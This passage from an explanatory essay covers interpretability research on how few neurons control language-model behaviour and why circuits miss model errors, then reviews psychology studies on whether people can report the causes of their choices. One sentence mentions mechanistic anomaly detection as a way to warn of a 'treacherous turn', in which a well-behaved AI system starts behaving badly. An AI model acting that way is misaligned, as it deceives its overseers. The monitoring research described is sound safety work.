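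Changing one component can change an output even when many components contribute to it. Arora and colleagues tested Llama on questions that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. By changing one neuron's strength, they could make Llama name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions. But for the question about Dallas, their search found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five tokens. Kamath and colleagues could change Claude's answer about whether a banana is yellow by scaling the output of a single attention head, although several heads appeared to check the statement.

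*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* is the clearest evidence for control with few components. In this study, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that could make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without examples or instructions in the prompt. Here a neuron is one number in an attention head's output. Their method works as follows:

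1. Measure how much each neuron's average activation changes when the prompt includes ten examples of the task.
2. Use gradients to estimate how adding that change would affect the correct answer, and select the neurons with the largest estimated benefit.
3. Repeatedly adjust which neurons are in the set and how strongly to change each one, so that the choice reflects how they affect one another.

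The experiments covered 12 tasks on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the six tasks where the answer did not appear in the prompt, average accuracy was between 1% and 4% without intervention. Changing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, raised it to between 86% and 89%. Changing thousands raised it only to 89% or 90%. Many tasks needed only 4 to 32 neurons.

Scoring the neurons one at a time was not enough to find these sets. Without the third step, 64 neurons reached only 53% to 72% on the same tasks. Some of the 16 neurons with the largest estimated benefits for English-to-French translation even lowered the correct answer's logit when changed alone. Spreading the neurons over several layers also helped for the smallest sets.

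The study supports the idea that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the same neurons contribute most when a model performs the task normally. Ernst and colleagues chose the neurons for their ability to start the behaviour, and the rest of the network still had to produce the answer. Writing longer texts about a chosen concept also took more neurons. With Gemma 2 9B, 1,024 neurons worked about as well as 3,584, and smaller sets worked less well. Across sets of 256 neurons for 150 concepts, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, which suggests that many of the neurons help to express concepts in general.

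## Explaining an output nobody expected

Changing 64 neurons can make a model translate into French, and keeping about 200 can preserve its average preference for the right verb form. Neither finding explains why a model gave one strange answer to one prompt. Most circuits and scores describe a network's average behavior over many prompts, and the average can hide the cases someone wants explained.

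### Four meanings of "unexpected"

An output is unexpected only relative to some expectation. The table lists four kinds, with invented examples for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Sense | What the output departs from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The correct answer | "John" gets a higher score than "Mary" |
| Unusual for the model | What the model does on similar inputs | "Mary" wins, but the heads that normally copy the name are inactive |
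| Improbable | The model's own probabilities | The program samples "them", which had a probability of 2% |
| Contrary to a forecast | An observer's prediction | The observer predicts "Mary", and the model's top token is "the" |

An output can be unexpected in some of these senses but not others. When a language model ranks 9.11 above 9.8, the answer is wrong, but it may also be the model's most probable answer, its usual answer to such questions, and what anyone familiar with the error would have predicted.

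An improbable output may have been selected by chance. When sampling produces a token that had a 2% probability, the network's components explain only why the probability was 2% rather than, say, 0.001%. Rerunning the prompt with new random draws helps to show how much chance contributed, since an error that appears in one run out of fifty needs a different explanation from one that appears in all fifty.

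To call an output unusual, we need a record of what is usual, which can include internal activity as well as outputs. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center about *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Researchers in this area look for strange activity inside a network, hoping it will warn of a treacherous turn, in which a system that has behaved well starts to behave badly.

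Whether a forecast fails depends partly on what the observer knows. Someone who knows only that GPT-2 small picks the right name on 99% of such prompts will predict the right name every time and miss every error. An explanation that identified what the errors have in common would improve the forecast, so we can test an explanation by checking whether it helps people predict errors.

### Choosing the alternative

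Explaining an output also requires an alternative to compare it with. The output that occurred and this alternative form a *contrast pair*.

The causes of an output can depend on which alternative it is compared with. For the Colosseum prompt, relation heads raise the scores of countries in general, so they help explain why the model wrote "Italy" rather than "Rome". They do much less to explain why it wrote "Italy" rather than "Albania", where the subject heads matter more. In direct logit attribution, changing the alternative changes every component's contribution.

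The natural comparison for a wrong answer is the right answer. This works for a choice between two names, but a long text may have many acceptable continuations, and the mistake may have begun several sentences before anyone could notice it.

### Counting the surprise that an explanation removes

A long enough list of causes can account for any output, so a measure of how well an explanation works should also count its length. Hilton (2024), in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, proposes to measure both in bits. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p), so a token with a probability of 2% carries 5.6 bits. *Surprise accounting* then uses the formula

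total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the choices that went into the explanation, and the second measures how much of the event the explanation leaves to chance. An explanation's net benefit is the surprise it removes minus the first term.

Hilton's worked example is a logic circuit built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate joins the two. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, that result would be a surprise of 256 bits.

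| Explanation | Cost in bits | Remaining surprise | Total | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 148.75 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 148.83 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 | 233 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing it removes most of the surprise and takes only one bit of explanation. The pattern of NOT gates makes the halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the expected share of TRUE outputs to 78%. The last pattern shows that one half is always the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

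Noticing the NOT gates adds 15 bits and removes 15.08, a net reduction of only 0.08 bits, but it is part of the complete explanation. A search that added one fact at a time and kept only those with a clear immediate benefit could have discarded it. In the same way, a search that ablates one component at a time can discard members of a distributed cause.

The bit counts depend on which alternatives one considers. Specifying the OR gate takes a single bit if the gate could only have been AND or OR. Choosing among all sixteen possible two-input gates would take 4 bits.

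The method also suits patterns better than single events. Explaining one token with a 2% probability can save at most 5.6 bits, but naming one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes 7.2. If the same head explained a hundred such tokens, naming it once would still take 7.2 bits, but the explanation could save up to 564. In 2024, ARC was still designing algorithms to find such explanations in neural networks, and a later ARC overview describes newer ideas as central to its research.

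### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

Wang and colleagues' 26 heads preserve most of GPT-2 small's average margin on the Mary and John task. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether the same circuit reproduces the model's errors. They generated 100,000 prompts and compared only the scores of the two names. GPT-2 small gave the higher score to the wrong name, the one that occurs twice, on 884 prompts.

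With all other heads set to their average outputs, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, close to the full model's 1. It made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of the prompts the model got wrong. On the other 84.8%, the circuit gave the correct name.

GPT-2 makes so few errors that overall agreement barely reflects how well the circuit reproduces them. The circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, but a rule that always picks the correct name would agree on 99.1% without using any information about GPT-2.

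Average margins can also hide the problem, because the omitted heads' effects can cancel out across prompts yet still change the margin on each one. Suppose a circuit's margin on one prompt is 0.3 and the omitted heads subtract 0.5. The full model then has a margin of −0.2 and answers wrongly, while the circuit answers correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits from three automatic search methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. All three methods selected circuits by how closely they matched the model's probabilities, whether or not the model was right. The circuits still missed most of the model's errors.

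One possible explanation is that errors tend to have small margins, so any slight inaccuracy in the circuit reverses them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to match each error with a prompt that the model answered correctly and whose margin differed in size by at most 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

| Circuit for the Mary and John task | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is right by a similar margin | Agreement when it is wrong |
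|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

Near ties therefore account for only a little of the gap on this task, but for much more on some others. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct choices and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct choices with margins similar to those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7%. The circuit seems to reproduce close decisions poorly whether the model gets them right or wrong. For Gemma-2 on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at three circuit sizes after matching by margin.

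The results also depend on what replaces the omitted components. When Zhang and colleagues took the replacement values from individual prompts with three different names instead of averages, the 26 heads reproduced 40.6% of errors, but their agreement on correct prompts fell to 91.2%. Giving errors half the total weight in the ACDC search similarly raised error reproduction from 9.3% to 37.0% and lowered agreement on correct prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

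### The missing heads

If the circuit leaves out whatever causes the errors, restoring the right heads should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched for additions to the 26 heads among 3,574 *head-position nodes*, each the output of one head at one position in the prompt. The search rewarded reproducing the errors, penalised losing correct answers or adding nodes, and selected 63 nodes.

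In a test on 26,000 new prompts, the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the enlarged one reproduced 75.1%, or 137 more. On the prompts the model got right, enlarging the circuit reduced its agreement with the model from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 prompts.

Two controls make this more convincing. Random additions with a matching structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors, with a range of 17.3% to 41.3%, so the choice of nodes matters. The second control added a constant to the repeated name's score in the original circuit, large enough to lower the circuit's agreement on correct prompts to the same 98.93%. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, which suggests that a circuit changed only to make more mistakes seldom makes the same ones as the model.

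The random additions did roughly double the original circuit's score, though. That would make sense if many omitted heads each contribute a little to the model's errors, but the study does not measure how much each one contributes. The enlarged circuit still misses a quarter of the errors. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set.

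### How "bone" can favour the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions work on the 137 recovered errors. One of these prompts is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct name is "Sara", but GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" higher. Logically, the object Courtney gives away has no bearing on which name comes next.

In the enlarged circuit, the object does affect the output. Some of the added heads read from the object's position, and what they read affects the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. To test this, the researchers replaced the information from the object with its counterpart from a prompt about a "snack". They left the rest of the prompt and the attention weights at the substituted outputs unchanged. The circuit then gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

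They repeated the substitution while holding the outputs of those four heads at their earlier values. Of the 107 corrections, 68 disappeared, so in those cases the object's influence passed through the four heads. The experiment doesn't identify which property of a bone makes the difference.

The signal from the four heads is also enough to cause most of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues patched only the altered part of this signal into the original circuit's name movers, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

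A second influence begins at the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents that name, which changes the keys that later heads use to find it. As a result, the name movers retrieve the name less, and the negative name movers, which lower its score, retrieve it more. Patching only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the errors, while patching the keys at any other position reproduced none.

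Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 of the 137 prompts must be in both groups. On those prompts, either change alone was enough. That resembles overdetermination. However, both tests used a reduced circuit in which most heads had average outputs, and the full model may combine the two influences differently.

### Failures on standard benchmarks

The Mary and John task has one right answer and one wrong one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of errors in freely written answers, where finding a contrast pair is a large part of the work. They used small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters for three benchmarks and 4 billion for the fourth. The models always output the highest-scoring token, so token selection was not random.

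Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which each failed answer left a correct path. Four larger language models each proposed a token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, at least two models proposed the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%.

The alternative token had to put the answer back on a correct path when it replaced the wrong token. Tan and colleagues took the highest-ranked such token from the model's own top ten. If there was none, they took it from a stronger model's top ten, and if that failed too, they chose one themselves. They also required the wrong token to lead by more than 1 logit, which excludes near ties that rounding could reverse.

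| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures collected | Share that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematical problems | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

The analysis excluded about two-thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because no single token would have corrected the answer. The remaining cases therefore overrepresent mistakes that depend on one word, and leave out those that build up over several steps or occur because the model can't do the task.

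Tan and colleagues explained the surviving cases by using a form of relevance propagation to divide the margin between the wrong token and its alternative among the words of the prompt. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, but it did in the 4-billion-parameter version.

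Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. But what counts as too little is a matter of judgement, and two annotators initially agreed on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 83% of the coding failures. Tan and colleagues did not measure agreement again on the other three benchmarks.

In a test on 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring words in the prompt always stopped the model from preferring the wrong token, and an average of 1.7 masked words was enough. With scores from plain gradients, the average was 3.7 words, and some failures remained. The scores therefore identify words that the error depends on. However, the test did not compare these results with masking random words, and the model may still produce a different wrong token after the masking.

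### One wrong word, layer by layer

The wording of the prompt did not clearly explain some failures. One prompt asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. The smallest Qwen3 model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First" instead of the "<<" that should have opened the first name. The margin was 5.25 logits, or odds of about 190 to 1. "First" is the word that follows the request in the prompt, so the model may have continued copying.

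The scores for the prompt's words showed strong support on both sides. Tan and colleagues therefore built an attribution graph that follows the relevance through the model's 28 layers, which they number from 0:

- In the early layers, support for "First" and support for "<<" grew at similar rates.
- At layer 16, support for "<<" jumped from 6.7 to 14.0, mostly because of the words "brackets such as" in the instruction, and overtook "First".
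- "First" then made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23.
- "<<" made large contributions at layers 22 and 24, but they were not enough to catch up.

The correct token was ahead partway through the network, but several later contributions together reversed the result, and no single layer was decisive. This account relies on relevance scores alone. Ablating layers 18, 20 and 23, separately and together, would test it more directly.

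Tan and colleagues explained a much smaller share of the mathematical errors. In one of them, the smallest model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately 1.4, and then added the digit 0. The true value is 1.4148, so the next digit should have been 1. Neither the scores for the prompt nor the graph showed why the model produced 0 instead of 1.

Tan and colleagues' graphs add up the relevance at each position and layer into one value, which would hide any disagreement between neurons that support different numbers. They think such errors need to be analyzed at the level of individual neurons. In another math case, nearly all the support for the wrong token came from the marker at the start of the text, and hardly any came from the reasoning the model had written. They interpret this as a bias within the model.

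They also looked for distinct types of failure among 23 cases that the prompt's words did not explain. They grouped the cases first by how support built up over the layers and then by where the support came from, and the two sets of clusters were unrelated. The largest shifts tended to occur in the last six to eight layers, but the cases did not divide into a few kinds of error, each with a typical cause.

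### Why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.8

In 2024, several language models became known for answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. That October, the nonprofit research organisation Transluce offered an explanation when it released Monitor, an interface for inspecting the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Among the neurons that influenced the wrong answer, Monitor identified one group associated with dates, particularly the September 11 attacks, and another associated with Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.8. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the model answered that 9.8 is bigger.

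The names of the groups come from another language model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to write a short description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. But a neuron that responds strongly to Bible verses may also respond to other things, such as any two numbers with a punctuation mark between them. The experiment therefore shows that the wrong answer depended on the silenced neurons, but not that the model treated the numbers as verses or dates.

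*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the same error to the way models divide text into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". It may then compare 11 with 9 as though they were whole numbers. This is compatible with Transluce's explanation, since verses, dates and software versions also put 11 after 9. The neurons might reflect a general habit of comparing whole numbers rather than cause it.

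Tokens cannot be the entire cause if the wording around the numbers also matters. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes this mistake in some prompt formats but not others. Its two main test prompts ask the same question about the same numbers, but one begins with "Q:", so any difference between the answers must come from something other than the numbers. The features it examines include decimal detection, confusion about a decimal's length and a bias towards certain formats, which suggests that several influences contribute to the answer.

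Correcting one comparison is also weak evidence that an intervention has fixed the model's ability to compare decimals. An intervention that made the model choose the shorter number, or the first number in the question, would also correct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" Asking about 9.8 and 9.85 would test for the length shortcut, and reversing the order of the numbers would test for the position shortcut. Silencing equally many other active neurons would show whether the dates and verses mattered or whether the original margin was so small that almost any disturbance could have reversed it.

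## What people can report about the causes of their choices

To find out why Llama answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, researchers could silence some of its neurons and run it again. They can't do this to a shopper who has just picked a pair of stockings, so psychologists usually ask her. Her answer is a *self-report*, a statement about what caused her decision. To check self-reports, researchers give different groups of people the same choice with one feature changed, and measure whether the change affects what they choose.

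### Explanations built from plausible theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When people explain a choice, they infer a plausible cause and report it, although this may feel like looking inward. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and tend to be wrong otherwise.

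In a supposed consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when the interviewer suggested it.

Some of the shoppers who denied that position affected their choice may have been right, but not all of them can have been. If 40 out of 100 shoppers chose the right-hand pair, and only 25 would have done so if position had no effect, then position changed at least 15 choices. Up to 25 of those 40 shoppers might have picked the same pair wherever it lay.

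Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of students who gave the target answer rose from 10% to 20% on average, so about half of those who gave it after a hint would probably have done so anyway. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason, although nearly all could remember them. They gave reasons such as that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

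When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. For each target answer, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number actually influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so students missed the influence entirely for some answers and greatly overreported it for others.

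In an experiment published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion as he walked around the room. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but said that it had just dawned on them or was the only thing left to try.

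After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the people said that the moving cord had helped. Maier had first shown some people another hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the moving cord had not. A twirling weight looks more like the solution, so it is a more plausible explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson limit their claim to the causes of thoughts and choices. They accept that people know the contents of their own minds, such as their sensations, plans and memories, better than anyone else does. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson believe him and agree that the image may have helped, but they deny that having it let him observe the process that produced the solution.

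### Comparing people with observers

If people explain their own choices with widely shared theories, observers who hold the same theories should explain those choices equally well. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a self-report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than predictions by observers who have a general description of the situation. This tests for *privileged access*, which is knowledge of one's own states that an observer with the same outside evidence would lack.

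Nisbett and Nancy Bellows applied the test to judgements about a job applicant. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, praised her academic record, mentioned that she had spilled coffee during her interview, or said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether readers expected to meet her. The readers made four judgements about her and said how each factor had affected each one. Observers who had not seen the file predicted the effects from brief descriptions of the factors.

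| Judgement | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' predictions | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers accurately reported what affected their judgements of intelligence, where most people agree on what should count, but observers' predictions were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three judgements, readers' reports were much closer to the observers' predictions than to the true effects.

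The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each one compares average reports with average effects for only five factors. With five points, an observed correlation of 0.14 is compatible with true values from about −0.85 to 0.91. The averages also don't show how well any one reader described her own judgement.

### Objections to the tests

Soon afterwards, two critics reanalysed the job-applicant data with different statistical tests and concluded that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. Others objected to the theory itself. In a review of the debate ten years on, the psychologist Peter White argued that the idea of a mental process was too vague and that clear tests of access to one were hard to find.

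Another objection is that researchers find the effect of position by comparing many shoppers' choices, which a single shopper can't do because she sees only one arrangement of stockings. However, someone who could observe the causes of her choice directly wouldn't need the comparison. The objection therefore explains why people fail to work out the effect, but it doesn't show that they can perceive it.

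*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that *demand characteristics*, cues in an experiment that suggest what the researcher expects, could explain the results. It also objects to treating the similarity between people's reports and observers' answers as evidence that people lack access to their own cognitive processes, since the two groups can reach the same answer in different ways. A reader might have noticed that the academic record impressed her, while an observer only guessed that it would.

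Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A factor that changed some choices may not have been the main reason for them, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports.

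The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, for instance by thinking aloud while they solve a problem. But they thought people have to reconstruct an answer if researchers ask for reasons later, or ask about something they never attended to. When other researchers tested the method, people who described their thinking only after finishing a task forgot or invented a good deal.

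This would explain many of the errors that Nisbett and Wilson describe, but part of their conclusion would still hold. If a shopper never attended to the position of the stockings, thinking aloud would not reveal its effect either.

Ben Newell and David Shanks made a related criticism in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. They argued that a fair test of awareness must be reliable, take place as close to the decision as possible, ask about the information that guided it, and be sensitive enough to detect whatever people know. The stocking study may have asked about the wrong information. If shoppers compared each pair with the previous one and kept the later pair unless it seemed worse, position affected only the order of the comparisons. A shopper could then truthfully say she had judged quality and ignored position. But the pairs were identical, so she still could not explain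 why the last one had seemed best.

Wilson later conceded that the claims of 1977 had gone too far, according to the encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion*.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when an individual gives a false explanation. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it.

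Each participant judged 15 pairs of faces. In three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected. The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, leaving 354 switches. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when switches they identified in later interviews are included. Even when they had unlimited time and the faces were less similar, they noticed no more than 27% of switches at the time. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% later said they would have noticed such a switch.

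People readily gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Raters who did not know which faces had been switched judged these explanations to be as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations cited a feature that only the substituted face had, so they could not have been about the original choice. Others still reflected the original choice, such as one that mentioned a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn.

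Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. They also consider the more radical possibility that people routinely invent explanations for their real choices too. The similarity between explanations for switched and unswitched choices doesn't establish this. A participant who believed she had chosen the face in front of her could reasonably infer that she had liked something about it. If the faces hadn't been switched, the feature she named might have influenced her choice.

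The researchers expected that most people would have noticed the switches if they had been looking for them, so a more sensitive test would probably have found more awareness. They replied that they wanted to study how people choose when they aren't suspicious, since people rarely watch for such tricks in everyday life.

The effect also appears with products that people can taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss such switches in studies that take attention, engagement with the task and social pressure into account.

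Choice blindness shows that people can explain a choice without accurately remembering which option they chose. It is weaker evidence about whether they know how much each consideration influences them across many choices, because the experiments did not estimate those influences.

### Estimating a judge's weights

*Policy capturing* estimates how much each piece of information, or cue, influences a person's decisions. Researchers show someone many cases that differ on several cues, such as homes with different sizes, locations and kitchens. They record the person's ratings and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce them:

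rating = b₀ + b₁ × size + b₂ × location + b₃ × kitchen + error.

If the cues share a common scale, b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure how much each one affected the ratings. The researchers then ask the person how much weight she gave each cue and compare her answers with the fitted weights. The method resembles the regression that Shah and colleagues used to score a network's components, except that the researchers vary the cues rather than parts of the person's brain.

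A person's stated weights may differ from the fitted weights for several reasons. She may lack insight, or the regression may be unable to separate the cues. If the larger homes in the set nearly always have better kitchens, many combinations of weights will fit her ratings almost equally well. She may also understand the question differently. Someone who would never live in a dangerous area might call safety her most important consideration, but if every home in the set is in a safe area, safety can't affect her ratings.

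In *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed early studies, mostly of clinical psychologists making diagnoses and stockbrokers assessing shares. They concluded that self-insight was poor, and that every study that compared the weights people stated with the weights fitted to their judgments had found serious discrepancies.

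Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all of these studies had found at least some agreement. They suggested that the clinicians and stockbrokers were repeating rules from their training, and might have given the same weights before seeing any cases. To test this, they recommended asking people for their weights in advance, or for the weights a typical colleague would use. Later reports would count as evidence of awareness only if they were more accurate than these answers.

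Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty changed how people reported their weights by showing students several sets of fitted weights and asking them to pick out their own. Many succeeded, which suggests that people may recognise a pattern of weights they can't accurately put into numbers. But a student might succeed just by remembering her most important cue, so recognition doesn't show that she knew the smaller weights.

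### Nine attributes and a hundred choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that much of the earlier work fitted the wrong model. It assumed that everyone multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. They allowed for three shortcuts, some of which people can combine:

- using only one attribute
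- giving every attribute that matters the same weight
- noting only which option is better on each attribute, without considering by how much

Only about 40% of their participants fitted the traditional model best.

In two studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes, and in a third they chose between real films. A table described each option by nine attributes. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't tell them they would have to report on it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and reported whether they had used each decision shortcut.

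For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between stated and fitted weights across the nine attributes. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Some people reached a correlation near 1 by naming the one attribute they had used, but excluding everyone who used a single attribute lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their whole combination, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

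The researchers then ran the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, but gave the observers much more information. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to infer that person's weights and method. Observers earned more money for more accurate answers, a bonus the original participants had not received. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the participants', at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' answers did for homes, and five times as much for films.

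These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80, and none predicted a higher one.

The advantage over observers shows that people knew something about their choices that couldn't be learned from the choices alone, but they may not have learned it by observing their own decision process. A participant might have known from experience that she hates small homes and inferred that size had mattered. Morris and colleagues think this can't explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who were demographically similar to the person they were judging did no better either.

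The results also contradict Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account less than they might seem to, because that account accepts that people can know their own preferences and may know of reactions peculiar to them. Someone who knows how much she likes space might accurately report how much weight she gives to size, even if she can't observe how that weight affected any particular choice.

Morris and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which researchers would use a subtle visual cue to change how people choose and then ask them what had changed. The test resembles the stocking study but adds fitted weights for each person. Carlson (2023) did part of this by experimentally shifting people's motives, and their reports changed to match. In another experiment, people described their own motives more accurately than observers did. However, people can report a new motive correctly without knowing what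 caused it.

A recent student thesis, Farber (2026), found a less favourable result. It asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes and then to rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had most influenced their choices, and guessing would give about 11%. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered, and Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from these estimates rather than from people's reports.

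The results of the study by Morris and colleagues may also not apply as well to most decisions outside a laboratory, because the study's conditions were favourable: its tables named every attribute that could matter, and most decisions don't come with such a list. Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others.

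### Influences too small to notice

A high correlation between stated and fitted weights mainly shows that people know their large weights. In an invented example, a person's fitted weights are 1.00 and 0.50 for two attributes and 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0 for the other seven. If she reports the first two correctly but gives the seven small weights in reverse order, her stated and fitted weights still have a correlation of 0.97.

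When Morris and colleagues left out attributes that people said had hardly mattered, the correlations stayed about the same, so people knew more than just which attributes they had ignored. This doesn't show that they could tell a weight of 0.06 from one of 0.12, and the fitted weights may not be precise enough to test that.

People may well misjudge small influences. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people look for causes as large as the effects they want to explain. Insomniacs in one study blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked smaller causes, such as an overheated room or smoking just before bed. People may also overestimate how many considerations contribute to a judgement. According to *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019), they form opinions of other people, foods and products after far less information than they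 expect to need, so a person who lists ten reasons for a choice may have used only two.

People can report some of what influences their choices, at least the main weights in repeated choices between clearly described options. But they often fail to report an influence that they would not regard as a reason, even when it changes many choices, as the position of the stockings did.

People are even less likely to discover a very small influence by watching their own behaviour. Suppose a consideration adds 0.02 to the log-odds of choosing one option, as much as each small component added in the invented network. It raises a 50% chance to 50.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, someone would need to compare about 157,000 choices made with the consideration and as many without it. A person who names such an influence after a single choice must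 be perceiving it directly or relying on a theory, and none of these experiments shows that people can perceive influences that small.

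## What language models can report about the causes of their outputs

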